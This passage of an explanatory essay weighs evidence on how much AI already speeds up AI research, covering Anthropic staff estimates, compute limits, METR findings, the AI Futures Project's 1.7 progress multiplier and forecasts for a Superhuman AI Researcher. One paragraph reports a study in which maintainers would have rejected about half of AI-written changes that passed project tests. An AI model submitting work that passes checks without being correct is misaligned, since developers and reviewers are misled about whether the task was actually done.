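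Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But their estimates are weak support for it, because developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions, since Greenblatt's formula requires a gain of only 3.5 times for the same doubling.

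The difference matters for estimating how much limited computing power already slows research. If researchers are 12 times as fast but the models are improving only twice as fast, most of the gain is lost to waiting for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If researchers are only 3 or 4 times as fast, these limits are weaker and the staff are greatly overestimating their gains. The published evidence fits both accounts.

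Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that Manhattan Project physicists who thought twice as fast would not have finished in half the time, a point much like Grace's. Researchers at an AI company face a similar limit because they have to share the same computers.

Under the square-root formula, speeding up researchers brings diminishing returns when the number of computers is fixed. Making researchers 100 times as fast makes methods improve 10 times as fast. However, if every new idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, faster thinking stops helping once all the computers are busy, as Amdahl's law implies. Nobody has tested which description holds at such speeds.

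METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Either the tools have been better than Greenblatt thought, or the limits have been weaker.

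The supply of computing is also growing, by about threefold a year according to Kwa. On Greenblatt's formula, that would multiply the pace of research by about 1.6 each year even if researchers got no faster. Some of that increase only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The case for a firm limit would be much stronger if chip supplies stopped growing, because software would then have to provide all the acceleration.

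### The AI Futures Project's multiplier

METR's assessment was also the biggest reason the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Taking 80% of the increase in Anthropic's index gives about the same result (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

This progress multiplier covers all AI progress, including progress from computing power, so Lifland and colleagues stress that it is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. It also depends on METR's guess that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. If AI accounted for half, the same calculation would give 1.45.

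A multiplier of 1.7 is about five months ahead of the project's *AI 2027* scenario. In forecasts published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers, would arrive.

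| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' self-reported gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
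| Keep only the runs of the project's full model that match a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model, which allows automation to speed up further automation, gives the earliest date. That date moves later if the runs also have to match a multiplier of 1.2 in May. Most of the other methods extend a trend, so their dates may be too late if progress speeds up further progress. The five dates are fairly close together, but they are not independent, because they draw on METR's estimate, data from one company and its employees' reports about themselves. A mistake in any of these could move several dates at once.

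### What AI can do without the researchers

A Superhuman AI Researcher would work without people, but the trials, surveys and code counts all measure people who use AI. METR's doubling measures a whole company, including both its people and its AI. The capabilities index scores models working alone, but how fast the scores rise depends on everyone and everything involved in improving the models.

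METR separately measures AI working alone by its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra had forecast about 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too low. The 12-hour figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contain too few long tasks to distinguish between the strongest models.

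A time horizon doesn't show how much a model speeds up its users. As with the Remote Labor Index, users still have to find out which of the model's attempts succeeded, and passing an automatic check may not prove that an attempt did. METR's *Notes* summarise a study from March in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the projects' tests. The agents worked without human feedback, and a developer using them could have corrected some of the changes before submitting them.

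Researchers with AI could therefore work ten times as fast as before, even if the same AI gets stuck within days when left alone. A laboratory could test this by giving the same research project and computing power to two identical sets of agents, one working alone and the other with the laboratory's usual staff. The difference between their results would show how much the staff still contribute. Comparing the staffed project with one run without AI would show how much the agents contribute, though the laboratory might struggle to find researchers willing to work without AI.
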